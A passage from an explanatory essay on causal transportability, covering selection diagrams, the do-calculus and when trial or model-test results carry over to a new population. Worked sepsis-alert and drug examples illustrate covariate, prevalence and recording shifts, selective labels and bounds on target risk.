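Recording a variable that affects the outcome may not be enough to carry a finding over. Suppose New Yorkers exercise more because they walk to work, and exercise improves the outcome. Suppose also that general health, which nobody has recorded, affects how much people exercise, whether they get treatment and how well they do. If the analyst ignores exercise, the path S → exercise → outcome stays open. Conditioning on exercise opens another path, S → exercise ← general health → outcome, because people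 who exercise equally in the two cities may not be equally healthy. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, give a diagram with this kind of hidden common cause and report that no number of samples would make the effect transportable.

### A difference between treatment and outcome

The third example concerns a variable that the treatment changes. Suppose a drug helps people recover partly by lowering their blood pressure and partly in other ways, and that it lowers blood pressure less often in New York, so the selection node points at blood pressure. Recovery depends on the drug and blood pressure in the same way in both cities. Among patients with normal blood pressure, 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it; among other patients, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it.

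In Los Angeles, the drug raises the share of patients with normal blood pressure from 20% to 70%. Recovery therefore rises from 48% to 78%, an effect of 30 percentage points. In New York, the drug raises the share with normal blood pressure only from 20% to 40%, so recovery rises from 48% to 66%, an effect of 18 points.

The formula for age would give another answer. If half of New York's patients take the drug, 30% of all patients there have normal blood pressure. Using that share for P*(z) gives recovery rates of 62% with the drug and 52% without it, a difference of 10 points. This is too low because the calculation gives treated and untreated patients the same blood pressure, which removes the benefit that works through it. Step 4 of the derivation has failed, since the treatment does change Z. The correct formula weights each group by its share among people who receive the treatment in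 question:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z|x)

New York's records can supply P*(z|x), the distribution of blood pressure among people who take the drug and among those who do not. The formula can use these records only if no hidden factor affects both drug-taking and blood pressure. If there might be one, P*(z|x) could differ between the cities even though the drug lowers blood pressure equally well in both. Pearl and Bareinboim's remedy is a second trial in New York to measure the drug's effect on blood pressure. That trial would not have to wait to see who recovers. The formula also requires that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. If one did, blood pressure would be a collider, like exercise in the earlier case.

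A hospital could use the same reasoning for a sepsis alert. Suppose its only relevant difference from the trial hospitals is how quickly nurses give antibiotics after an alert. It could switch the alert on in some wards and off in others, measure the time to antibiotics, and combine the result with the trial's data on how deaths depend on that time. This would take far fewer patients than counting deaths. But the hospital would have to assume that its patients respond to antibiotics as the trial's patients did. It would also have to make the hard-to-defend assumption that no hidden factor, such as how ill a patient looks, affects both the speed of treatment and the risk of death.

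### When no formula exists

In some selection diagrams, no formula can recover the treatment's effect in the target population from the trial's results and the target's records. In the smallest such diagram, which Pearl and Bareinboim identify, the treatment affects the outcome, a hidden factor affects both, and a selection node points at the outcome. The trial's results may not apply in the target because the outcome's mechanism may differ there. The target's records do not give the effect either, because the hidden factor distorts the comparison between treated and untreated people.

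To prove that no formula exists, it is enough to find two models that fit the diagram and agree on all the available data but imply different effects in the target. Suppose half the patients in each place are robust and half are frail, and nobody records which. Doctors in both places can tell, and they give the drug only to the robust patients.

| Recovery rate | Source | Target under model A | Target under model B |
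|---|---|---|---|
| Robust patients with the drug | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Frail patients without the drug | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Frail patients with the drug | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Robust patients without the drug | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| If everyone received the drug | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| If no one received the drug | 50% | 50% | 60% |

The trial in the source finds recovery rates of 70% with the drug and 50% without it. Ordinary records in both places show that 80% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients recover. Both models fit all these figures, but giving the drug to everyone in the target would raise recovery by 20 points under model A and lower it by 10 points under model B.

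Model B is plausible. In the target, the drug does nothing for robust patients and harms frail ones, and doctors give it only to robust patients. An analyst who saw identical records from the two hospitals and a successful trial at one might well conclude that the drug would work at the other. A million more records would not correct the mistake, because they would show the same 80% and 40%. The records would also look the same if none of the frail patients would recover on the drug, or if all of them would. The target's data alone are compatible with any effect between −30 and +70 points.

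In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) prove the point with a more compact pair of models. Every variable is 0 or 1. The hidden factor U is a fair coin toss, and people take the treatment (X = 1) exactly when U = 1, so X = U. S is 0 in the source and 1 in the target. The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1".

- Model 1: Y = X ⊕ U ⊕ S
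- Model 2: Y = S or (X ⊕ U)

In the source, both equations reduce to Y = X ⊕ U, so the models agree on the source's records and on any experiment there. In the target's records, X always equals U, so Y is always 1 in both models. But if an experimenter in the target sets X regardless of U, Y is 1 half the time in model 1 and always in model 2. (The published proof swaps these two results in its last line, though its own table of values gives them correctly.)

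The compact pair has two limitations. First, the proof requires every combination of observed values to have some chance of occurring, but Y is never 1 in the source's records. Reversing Y at random a quarter of the time in both models fixes this and changes the target results to 1/2 and 3/4. Second, setting X to 1 instead of 0 changes nothing in either model, so the two differ in how many people would recover but not in whether the treatment helps, while Models A and B differ in both.

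The problem disappears if there is no hidden factor, because P*(y|do(x)) then equals P*(y|x) and the target's records are enough without the trial. It also disappears if there is no selection node on the outcome, because the trial's result then carries over unchanged. Recording who is frail would also help, but only if some frail patients received the drug and some robust ones did not.

An analyst who can do none of this may still be able to bound the effect in the target population. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) breaks that effect into factors and derives bounds on each, using a source experiment only where the relevant selection nodes are separated from the quantity in question. The bounds on different factors can come from different experiments. Such bounds are more useful to a hospital than a precise number from a mistaken formula, though they may be too wide to show whether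 a treatment helps.

### What the completeness result means

The examples don't show whether a formula could still exist in the cases where these methods fail. The answer depends on the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Rule 1 allows adding or dropping an observation, rule 2 allows exchanging an intervention for an observation, and rule 3 allows adding or dropping an intervention. Each rule applies only when certain variables are separated in the graph. The derivation for age used rule 1 to drop the city at step 3 and rule 3 to drop the treatment at step 4.

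To transport an effect, the analyst starts with P(y|do(x), s*), the distribution of y in the target population when x is set by intervention, and rewrites it until no term contains both a do and an s*. The trial in the source population then supplies the terms with a do, and the target's records supply the terms with an s*.

In *Transportability of Causal Effects*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) proved that this method is complete, meaning that if no sequence of the three rules produces a suitable expression, no formula exists. They also gave an algorithm that takes any selection diagram and either returns a correct formula or identifies the part of the diagram that rules one out, which they call an s-hedge. Roughly, an s-hedge is a group of variables that includes the treatment, feeds into the outcome and is connected by hidden common causes, with a selection node pointing at a member other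 than the treatment. The smallest s-hedge contains only the treatment and the outcome, as in the table of robust and frail patients.

When the algorithm fails, two models like A and B must exist, so a larger sample or a better statistical technique cannot help. The analyst needs a new kind of data or a further assumption.

Although the algorithm is complete, it depends on the analyst supplying a correct diagram. If the analyst wrongly leaves out a selection node, the algorithm will return a wrong formula without warning. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) tries to reduce this dependence with a Bayesian method that looks for S-admissible sets when the graph is unknown. How much anyone can know about where two populations differ is a separate dispute.

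The result is also a worst-case analysis, because it covers every set of equations that fits the graph. More specific assumptions can make transport possible where the algorithm fails. For example, if a treatment added exactly 6 points to everyone's health score, its average effect would be 6 in any population, however its members differed. When no general formula exists, Bareinboim and Pearl, in *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments*, suggest assuming that some relationships are linear or monotonic (never changing direction). Such assumptions need their own justification, and monotonicity might not narrow the range of possible effects much. In the example of robust and frail patients, assuming that the drug never makes anyone worse would rule out model B but still allow any effect from 0 to +70 points.

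When a formula does exist, it shows which data to collect. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams, a treatment changes W, which changes Z, which affects the outcome, and the populations differ only in how Z responds to W. The formula is

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) Σ_w P(w|do(x)) P*(z|w)

The target population's records only have to provide P*(z|w), the relation between the two intermediate variables, so they do not have to include the treatment or the outcome. That could save a hospital a great deal of work, because outcomes such as deaths or relapses can take years to collect.

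### Combining several sources

Two trials together can reveal an effect that neither could reveal separately. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, consider a drug that affects survival only through a biomarker, such as blood pressure. Source A matches the target in how the drug changes blood pressure but may differ in how blood pressure affects survival. Source B matches the target in how blood pressure affects survival but may differ in how the drug changes it. The formula takes one part from each:

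P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P_a(z|do(x)) P_b(y|do(z))

Suppose the drug raises the share of patients with normal blood pressure by 40 percentage points in source A, where normal blood pressure raises survival by 10 points. The drug's effect on survival there is 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. In source B, the drug raises the share by only 10 points, but normal blood pressure raises survival by 30 points, so the effect is 0.1 × 30 = 3 points. In the target, the drug raises the share by 40 points, as in A, and normal blood pressure raises survival by 30 points, as in B, so the effect is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points.

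An ordinary meta-analysis, which averages results across studies, would give an estimate between 3 and 4 points. Adding more trials like these two would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 12. Bareinboim and Pearl object to averaging in general because it tends to blur the differences between studies instead of using them. The alternative depends on knowing which mechanism each source shares with the target. This formula uses no data from the target, so the calculation would not reveal a mistake about which mechanisms are shared. The method also requires that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and survival.

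The theory also covers cases where researchers can run only some experiments. They can't directly set a person's cholesterol level, for example, but they can assign diets. In a diagram that Bareinboim and Pearl analyse, diet affects cholesterol, cholesterol affects a biomarker, and the biomarker affects heart failure. One source has an experiment that changes diet, and another has one that changes the biomarker. Neither source would be enough by itself, even with both experiments, but the two sources together give the effect of cholesterol on heart failure in the target.

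In a second pair of diagrams, the reverse is true, and the two experiments are enough when run in the same source but not when split between the sources. The number of trials is therefore a poor guide to how much researchers can learn from them about a new population. Their value depends on which variables the researchers changed, where, and which mechanisms those places share with the target. The do-calculus is complete for these cases as well, so an analyst can find out before anyone pays for a trial whether its results, together with the existing data, would be enough.

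## Which of a provider's test results carry over to a deployer?

Selection diagrams also apply to a simpler question than whether a treatment works elsewhere: how often a finished model will be wrong in a new population. Once the company has trained its sepsis model, the model is a fixed function f that turns a patient's inputs x into a prediction f(x). A loss function ℓ assigns each prediction a penalty, for example 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The model's target risk is its average loss among the deployer's patients:

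R*(f) = E*[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

E* means the average over the target population. If each mistake has a penalty of 1, a model that is right for 81% of the hospital's patients has a target risk of 0.19. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) uses this definition for any fixed model, including one whose workings the evaluator cannot see.

Target risk measures a model's predictions, not patients' health, and predictions can improve while patients do worse. Suppose a model sorts 200 cancer patients into 100 at high risk and 100 at low risk. All of them receive a demanding therapy, and 60 of the high-risk patients and 20 of the low-risk patients die within a year. If the hospital then uses the model to withhold the therapy from high-risk patients, and 80 of them die instead of 60, total deaths rise from 80 to 100. The model's AUC also rises, from 0.71 to 0.80, because withholding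 the therapy made more of its high-risk predictions come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) analyses such cases and warns against judging a deployed model by its discrimination alone. Estimating the effect of using a model requires a trial or the transport methods for causal effects, because the effect also depends on staff and workflow.

### Why the deployer's inputs are not enough

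A hospital has its patients' inputs long before it knows their outcomes. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating an arbitrary model's target risk from those inputs and the company's test data requires an assumption about the kind of shift. Together with the inputs and test data, that assumption must determine the chance of each outcome given the inputs in the new population.

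A simple model shows the problem. Its only input is whether the patient has a fever, and it flags every patient who does. In the company's tests it flags 170 patients in 1,000, and at the hospital it flags 240 in 1,000.

| Per 1,000 patients | Company's tests | Hospital, if only the input mix differs | Hospital, if only prevalence differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 170 | 240 | 240 |
| Have sepsis | 100 | 131 | 200 |
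| Correct alerts | 80 | 113 | 160 |
| False alerts | 90 | 127 | 80 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 18 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 47% | 67% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 85% | 88% |

The middle column shows what happens if a patient with a fever is as likely to have sepsis at the hospital as in the tests. The last column shows what happens if a patient with sepsis is as likely to have a fever at the hospital as in the tests. The hospital's records so far are consistent with both. Any method that uses only these records must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one.

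Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical method for estimating a model's accuracy in a new population. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of test cases above it equals the model's accuracy in the tests. The share of new cases above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the team proved that the method must fail for some kinds of shift, and a hospital cannot tell from its inputs whether it faces one of them.

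### If only the input mix differs

S → inputs → outcome

The selection node S points only at the inputs, so this is covariate shift. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 75% of older patients. If 80% of the company's test patients are under 65, its accuracy in the tests is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%. At a hospital where only 30% are under 65, its accuracy is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 75% = 81%. The result for each age group carries over to the hospital, but the 91% average does not. The hospital can calculate its own average from the age-group results and its patients' ages, without knowing who had sepsis.

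Importance weighting gives the same answer by weighting each test patient by P*(x)/P(x), the ratio of how common such patients are in the two populations. A younger patient has a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and an older patient a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. Among 1,000 test patients, the model was wrong for 40 of the 800 younger ones and 50 of the 200 older ones. The weighted number of errors is 40 × 0.375 + 50 × 3.5 = 190, an error rate of 19%. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the original 91%, because the weighted estimate depends mostly on the 200 older patients.

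With dozens of inputs, there are too many combinations to count how common each one is. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, instead train a second model to tell which population a patient came from and use its estimated odds as weights. Their method requires that patients with the same inputs have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations, and that every kind of patient in the target could also occur in the source. It does not require the prediction model itself to be correct, which matters because deployers often have reason to doubt the model they are checking.

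They call a variable a prediction error modifier if the model's average error varies with it, as it does with age here. A company that wants its results to be useful elsewhere should break them down by each such variable, in narrow enough groups. If the model is right for 80% of patients aged 65 to 84 and 55% of those aged 85 or over, the company's figure of 75% for all older patients comes from testing four patients in the first group for every one in the second. At a hospital where half of the older patients are 85 or over, the figure would be 67.5%, and a calculation that put all older patients in one group would miss the difference.

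Calculating weights for many inputs also takes data from both organisations. Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that training a model to tell two populations apart requires patient records from both, and that analysts must train a new model for each new site. Published subgroup results avoid this exchange of records, but they cover only the subgroups the provider chose.

Calibration behaves differently from accuracy. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) proves that a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated if only the input mix changes and every kind of patient in the new population was also in the old one. Its AUC can still change with the spread of patients' risks. If a model is well calibrated for some patients and badly for others, its average calibration also changes with the mix.

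### If only prevalence differs

S → outcome → inputs

This prevalence shift cut the alert's positive predictive value from 47% to 14%. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC carry over, but positive predictive value and calibration do not.

The hospital can correct both once it knows its own prevalence, which it may be able to estimate without any outcome data. If the alert has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the share of patients it flags is 0.8 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p), where p is the prevalence. If the alert flags 11.4% of patients, then p is 2%. To correct a predicted risk, the hospital multiplies the predicted odds by the odds of sepsis among its own patients divided by the odds in the provider's test population. These corrections work only if the two populations differ in prevalence alone. If the hospital's patients without sepsis have more fevers, for instance, and the fevers trigger extra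 alerts, the formula will overestimate prevalence.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined the effects of changes in prevalence on 30 medical imaging tasks. Such a change can spoil calibration, make the original decision threshold a poor choice and change common performance scores. In one illustration, the share of malignant cases falls from a half to a tenth while sensitivity and specificity stay at 80% and 90%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary score with a maximum of 1, falls from 0.70 to 0.56. The proposed remedy is to estimate the new prevalence, recalibrate the model and then choose the decision threshold.

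Developers often make a rare disease more common in their test data than in practice by collecting extra examples of it. The RARE25 challenge, which Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) describe in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, asked teams to detect early cancerous changes in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that raises the risk of cancer. The test collection had about seven normal images for every abnormal one, so the organisers resampled it to a ratio of 100 to 1 to imitate routine check-ups. Several of the 11 teams' models separated normal from abnormal images well, but most had low positive predictive values at the threshold that caught 90% of abnormal images. Low values are hard to avoid when abnormal images are so rare. At 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 72% of flagged images would be abnormal at the original ratio, but only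 15% at 100 to 1.

The two diagrams roughly match two uses of medical models. A prognosis usually predicts an effect, such as a heart attack in ten years' time, from causes such as age and diabetes. A diagnosis usually infers a cause, the disease, from effects such as symptoms. If the hospitals differ only in the causes, calibration should be stable for prognosis and AUC for diagnosis. Van Amsterdam tested the prediction about AUC on 1,170 validation studies of 342 models for cardiovascular disease. The variance of the relative change in AUC at new sites was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This result fits the theory, but only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration measurements.

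Van Amsterdam also concludes that if both AUC and calibration stay the same at every test site, the sites probably did not differ in any way that matters. A company that reports steady calibration and a varying AUC for a prognostic model has therefore given better evidence that the model will hold up elsewhere than one that reports no change in either.

A sepsis alert fits neither diagram exactly, because it uses both age, which affects the risk of sepsis, and temperature, which sepsis affects. Inputs can also share a cause with the outcome. Yellow fingers help predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If smoking is more common among one hospital's patients than another's, the chance of cancer given yellow fingers and the chance of yellow fingers given cancer may both differ between the hospitals.

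### If the same inputs imply a different risk

inputs → outcome ← S

With a selection node on the outcome, patients with identical records can have different risks in the two places. For example, an infection may be more resistant to antibiotics in one region. No test result then carries over by itself, and reweighting the inputs cannot correct it, so the hospital needs outcomes from its own patients.

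A deployer needs about 246 patients with sepsis to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points. At a prevalence of 2%, that means following roughly 12,300 patients.

Meanwhile, the deployer can ask how wrong its assumptions would have to be to change its decision. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, start by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes in both populations, then shift the distribution of outcomes by a chosen amount. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means multiplying the odds by a chosen number. In the fever example, 47% of flagged patients have sepsis if only the input mix differs. That would fall to 31% if the hospital's patients had half the odds of sepsis that the company's patients had at the same temperature, and rise to 64% if they had twice the odds. A hospital that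 would find the alert useful at 31% need not worry much about the assumption. The analysis doesn't show which multiplier is right, so someone has to judge the plausible range.

### If the records differ

true inputs → recorded inputs ← S

The model receives only recorded inputs. Suppose the hospital's thermometers read half a degree too low, so a patient's temperature of 38.6°C is recorded as 38.1°C. A hospital that knows this can add half a degree to every reading, and the company's results apply again if nothing else differs.

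Some recording differences cannot be corrected because the information is missing, as when the hospital doesn't order a blood test that the model expects. The company could instead delete that test's results from a copy of its own labelled data and rerun the model to see how much worse it does. Correcting a difference and simulating it both require knowing what changed. Without that knowledge, the hospital needs local outcomes here too.

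Importance weighting can make matters worse. It would match the hospital's patients with a recorded temperature of 38.1°C to the company's patients with a true temperature of 38.1°C, who were less feverish and so less likely to have sepsis.

Hospitals also differ in which tests they order and when. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) note in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* that developers often discard this information in the hope of making a model more portable. The team trained models on patients admitted on weekdays to predict deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests in the first 24 hours. They then tested the models on patients admitted at weekends, when staff order tests in a different pattern. A model that also learned to predict which tests doctors would order, and when, did better on the weekend patients than models that ignored the pattern.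 But both groups came from the same hospital database, so the result may not extend to hospitals with entirely different routines.

The table lists what each kind of difference implies. "Must" means only that the calculation needs the information, not that either party has a duty to supply it.

| Kind of difference | What carries over | What the provider must disclose | What the deployer must measure |
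|---|---|---|---|
| Input mix only | Results for each sufficiently narrow subgroup; calibration, if it was good for every kind of patient | Results by subgroup, with the number of patients in each, or patient-level test data | Its own mix of inputs |
| Prevalence only | Sensitivity, specificity and AUC | Sensitivity and specificity at each threshold, and the prevalence in the tests | Its own prevalence, directly or from the share of patients flagged |
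| Relation of inputs to outcomes | No performance figure by itself | How it defined outcomes and when it collected the data | Outcomes for its own patients |
| Recording | All results, once someone corrects the difference | Devices, units, definitions and handling of missing values; labelled test data if the deployer cannot undo the change | How its own records differ, or else outcomes for its own patients |

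A hospital has to use what it knows about its patients and equipment to justify its choice of row, because it can't determine the row from the company's test report. More than one row may apply.

### Patients the provider never tested

Reweighting fails for groups that the provider's tests left out. Suppose the provider tested the model on nobody aged 85 or over, but this group makes up 15% of the hospital's patients. Another 30% are under 65, where the model is right 95% of the time, and 55% are aged 65 to 84, where it is right 75% of the time. The tested groups contribute 0.3 × 95% + 0.55 × 75% = 69.75 percentage points to overall accuracy. The total could be anywhere between about 70% and 85%, depending on how the model does with the oldest patients.

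A group with only a few test patients causes a milder version of this problem, because each patient gets a very large weight and a single error can shift the estimate. Testing at several sites can help. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) combines studies to estimate sensitivity and AUC in a target population, and requires only that each kind of patient could occur in at least one of the studies. A provider with one test site full of young patients and another full of old ones can therefore estimate performance at a hospital that has both. The method still assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes across the sites.

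### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

A company may also lack outcomes for many of its own test patients. A hospital confirms some diagnoses only in patients whose doctors ordered a test, and a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approved their loans. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose doctors at the company's test hospitals ordered the confirming test for 90% of patients under 65 but only 30% of older ones. Of the 1,000 test patients, 720 younger and 60 older ones have known outcomes. The model is right for 93% of these 780 patients, compared with 91% of all 1,000 and 81% of patients at the hospital with more older patients. The company's 93% figure is now 12 points too high for that hospital.

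Ulichney and Coston correct for both problems together:

R*(f) = E[P*(x)/P(x) × D/π(x) × ℓ]

The formula averages over the source population. D is 1 if a patient's outcome is known and 0 if not, and π(x) is the share of similar patients whose outcomes are known. Each older patient with a known outcome gets a weight of 3.5/0.3, or about 11.7, because that patient represents both untested patients at the company's sites and the extra older patients at the new hospital. The formula gives the correct error of 19%, but 15 mistakes among 60 older patients account for more than nine-tenths of it.

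Such large weights make the estimate unstable, so the pair propose a combined estimator. It first uses the labelled patients to estimate the model's typical error for each kind of patient, and averages these predicted errors over the hospital's patients. It then uses the weighted formula to correct for mistakes in the predictions. The bias depends on the product of the errors in the two parts, so small errors in both add little bias.

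The researchers tested their estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different patients. In experiments with simulated outcomes, where they could calculate the true error, their estimator had the least bias at all three. With real laboratory tests as outcomes, the unadjusted estimate was sometimes much more optimistic than the new one, for example for signs of heart strain at two of the hospitals. Nobody knows the true error for these outcomes because doctors did not test every patient.

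The formula assumes that the recorded inputs explain who got tested. Doctors often order a test because a patient looks ill, which the record may not show. When Ulichney and Coston simulated a hidden factor that affected both testing and outcomes, every estimator they tried became more biased as the factor's influence grew. The same happened when they let the relation between inputs and outcomes differ between the hospitals.

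### Bounds on the target risk

Evidence that does not determine the target risk may still put an upper limit on it. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) look for the largest average loss a model could have in any target population consistent with the source data and the selection diagram. If that worst case is acceptable, the deployer can start using the model before collecting any outcomes of its own.

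For variables with few possible values, the method lists every way each variable could respond to its causes. A yes-or-no outcome with one yes-or-no cause has four possible responses: always yes, always no, the same as the cause, or the opposite. An optimiser then looks for the mix of responses that fits the source data and makes the model's error as large as possible. The list grows very quickly with more variables, so for larger problems the method uses neural networks to search for the worst case.

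In one simulated example, the outcome depends on ten recorded causes and a hidden factor. A variable W indicates the hidden factor, but more reliably in some populations than in others. Another variable, Z, is an effect of the outcome and matches it at least nine times in ten in every population.

| What the model reads | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in one possible target |
|---|---|---|---|
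| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

A company choosing by its own tests would pick the first model, which does little better than chance in this target. The search for a worst case put the model's worst-case error at about 90%, but the true figure is higher, because the model would nearly always be wrong if W nearly always indicated the opposite of the hidden factor, which the diagram allows. An upper bound from a numerical search is safe only if the search finds the true maximum, which a deployer would have trouble checking.

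Bounds are most useful before deployment. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) shows that once a deployer has enough labelled cases of its own, those cases narrow down the target population more than the source data and diagram do, which makes the bounds obsolete.

### Models built to rely on stable relations

A provider can try to build a model whose predictions do not depend on anything that differs between sites, instead of correcting the test results afterwards. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) relaxed the covariate shift assumption to require that it hold only for a subset of the inputs, and the model uses only that subset. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) shows that predictions are stable if the outcome's own mechanism is stable and no open path in the causal graph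 that includes an unstable arrow connects the chosen inputs to the outcome.

Sometimes no useful subset exists. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, consider a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data do not record, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, but prescribing habits differ between hospitals. The selection node therefore points at aspirin:

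S → aspirin ← smoking → lung cancer → chest pain ← aspirin

Aspirin is a collider because the prescribing habits and smoking both influence its use, so conditioning on it makes the prediction depend on those habits. Conditioning on chest pain has the same effect, because aspirin influences it. The only stable subset of the predictors is the empty one, and a model that uses no predictors assigns every patient the same predicted risk.

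Their solution is to compute the prediction as if someone had assigned aspirin by intervention:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

The symbol ∝ means that the analyst rescales the results so that the probabilities of cancer and no cancer add to 1. The formula accounts for aspirin's effect on pain but ignores what taking aspirin suggests about smoking. Suppose 10% of patients have lung cancer. Without aspirin, 60% of those with cancer and 10% of the others have chest pain, and aspirin halves both figures. A patient without pain then has a 4.7% chance of cancer without aspirin and a 7.6% chance with it, because aspirin may be hiding the pain. These predictions don't depend on how often a hospital prescribes aspirin.

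Relying only on stable relations can make a model less accurate. Where doctors do prescribe aspirin mainly to smokers, the stable model ignores a real clue. In the simulated example with W and Z, the model that uses only the ten causes is perfectly stable, but it is wrong five times as often as the one that uses Z. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues observe in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) that ordinary training often beats methods that look for stable relations on realistic benchmarks. The available data are seldom enough to identify which relations are stable, and stable relations may predict poorly in the population at hand.

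They ask whether such methods do better with a few labelled cases from the deployer. The provider supplies several candidate models, each of which relies on a different set of possibly stable inputs, and the deployer's cases help to choose between them. For linear regression, the answer depends on Δ, the gap in target risk between the best candidate and the others. Up to constants, a deployer with n labelled cases can benefit if Δ is larger than log(number of candidates)/n. Below that, no method can reliably do as well as the best candidate. Halving Δ therefore doubles the number of cases needed, and could quadruple it with a standard comparison of the candidates on held-out cases.

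Large shifts tend to produce large margins between models, because those that rely on unstable relations then do much worse than the rest. A deployer whose patients differ greatly from the provider's may therefore need fewer local outcomes to choose a model than a deployer whose patients differ slightly. The result assumes plenty of source data and limits on how far the inputs shift. It applies to choosing a model, but measuring the chosen model's error precisely may take many more cases.

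### Several changes at once

An older population may also have more sepsis, so a hospital can face two kinds of shift together. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) covers some of these cases. It assumes that the outcome and a few inputs may shift together, but that the remaining inputs have the same distribution among patients who match on the outcome and those few inputs. For example, age and sepsis rates could both differ as long as septic 78-year-olds have similar blood counts everywhere. Under that assumption, the method estimates performance without new outcome data and identifies the inputs responsible for the change.

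A change in the population can also coincide with a fault in the records. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, in which case more of them will leave. It may also fall because the system failed to link listening records to accounts and entered zeros, in which case the subscribers haven't changed.

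The team compared importance weighting with optimal transport, a method that matches new users to labelled ones and assumes outcomes have stayed the same. The table shows how far each estimate was from the model's actual F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assume no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
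|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to link | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the kind of change it assumes but did worse than no adjustment for the other kind. When both changes happened, no adjustment worked better than either method.

Leest and colleagues' own method, counterfactual model testing, treats the two changes separately. It uses system logs, such as flags for failed links or the age of a stored value, to identify which recording steps have changed. It then introduces the same faults into older data with known outcomes and reweights those data to match the current population, using only variables that the faults did not affect. Finally, it scores the model's predictions on the resulting data.

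On 12 public datasets with some values deliberately removed, the combined method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for no adjustment. For the streaming service, the errors were 3.0, 4.9 and 13.5 points, in the same order. The combined method was not always best. When values were missing from a set of loan data, for example, making no adjustment gave a slightly better estimate of F1.

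Running the same test with and without one of the faults can give an estimate of how much fixing that fault would help. In one week of the streaming example, a failed link affected many subscribers, but fixing it would have improved the model very little. Correcting a payment code would have helped most. A hospital could use such a test to decide whether to fix a faulty laboratory feed or an outdated list of medications first.

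In the main experiments, the researchers introduced the faults themselves and specified them as inputs to the method. A hospital would have to find the faults itself, and the company would have to share labelled data or run the tests for the hospital. The method also assumes that patients who match on the unaffected variables have otherwise stayed the same, including in their risk. In the eighth week of the streaming example, the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled, for reasons the team could not determine, and the method missed a sharp fall in the model's performance. The outcomes needed to detect that fall took 37 days to arrive.

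## What happened when development economists checked whether trial results travel?

Methods for carrying a test result over to a new population depend on assumptions that a hospital can seldom check. Development economists, who study policy in poorer countries, can check more easily. They have run randomised trials of cash transfers, deworming tablets, small loans and many other programmes, often in several countries. A researcher can set one trial's result aside, predict it from the others and measure the error.

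The most thorough check of this kind concerns electricity bills in the United States. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) analysed 111 randomised trials at 58 electric utilities, with 8.6 million households. Development economists soon took up the findings. A World Bank blog post about an earlier draft urged evaluators to ask how their partner organisations differ from other possible partners, and to compare the people in a trial with those the programme is meant for.

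### The same letter at 111 sites

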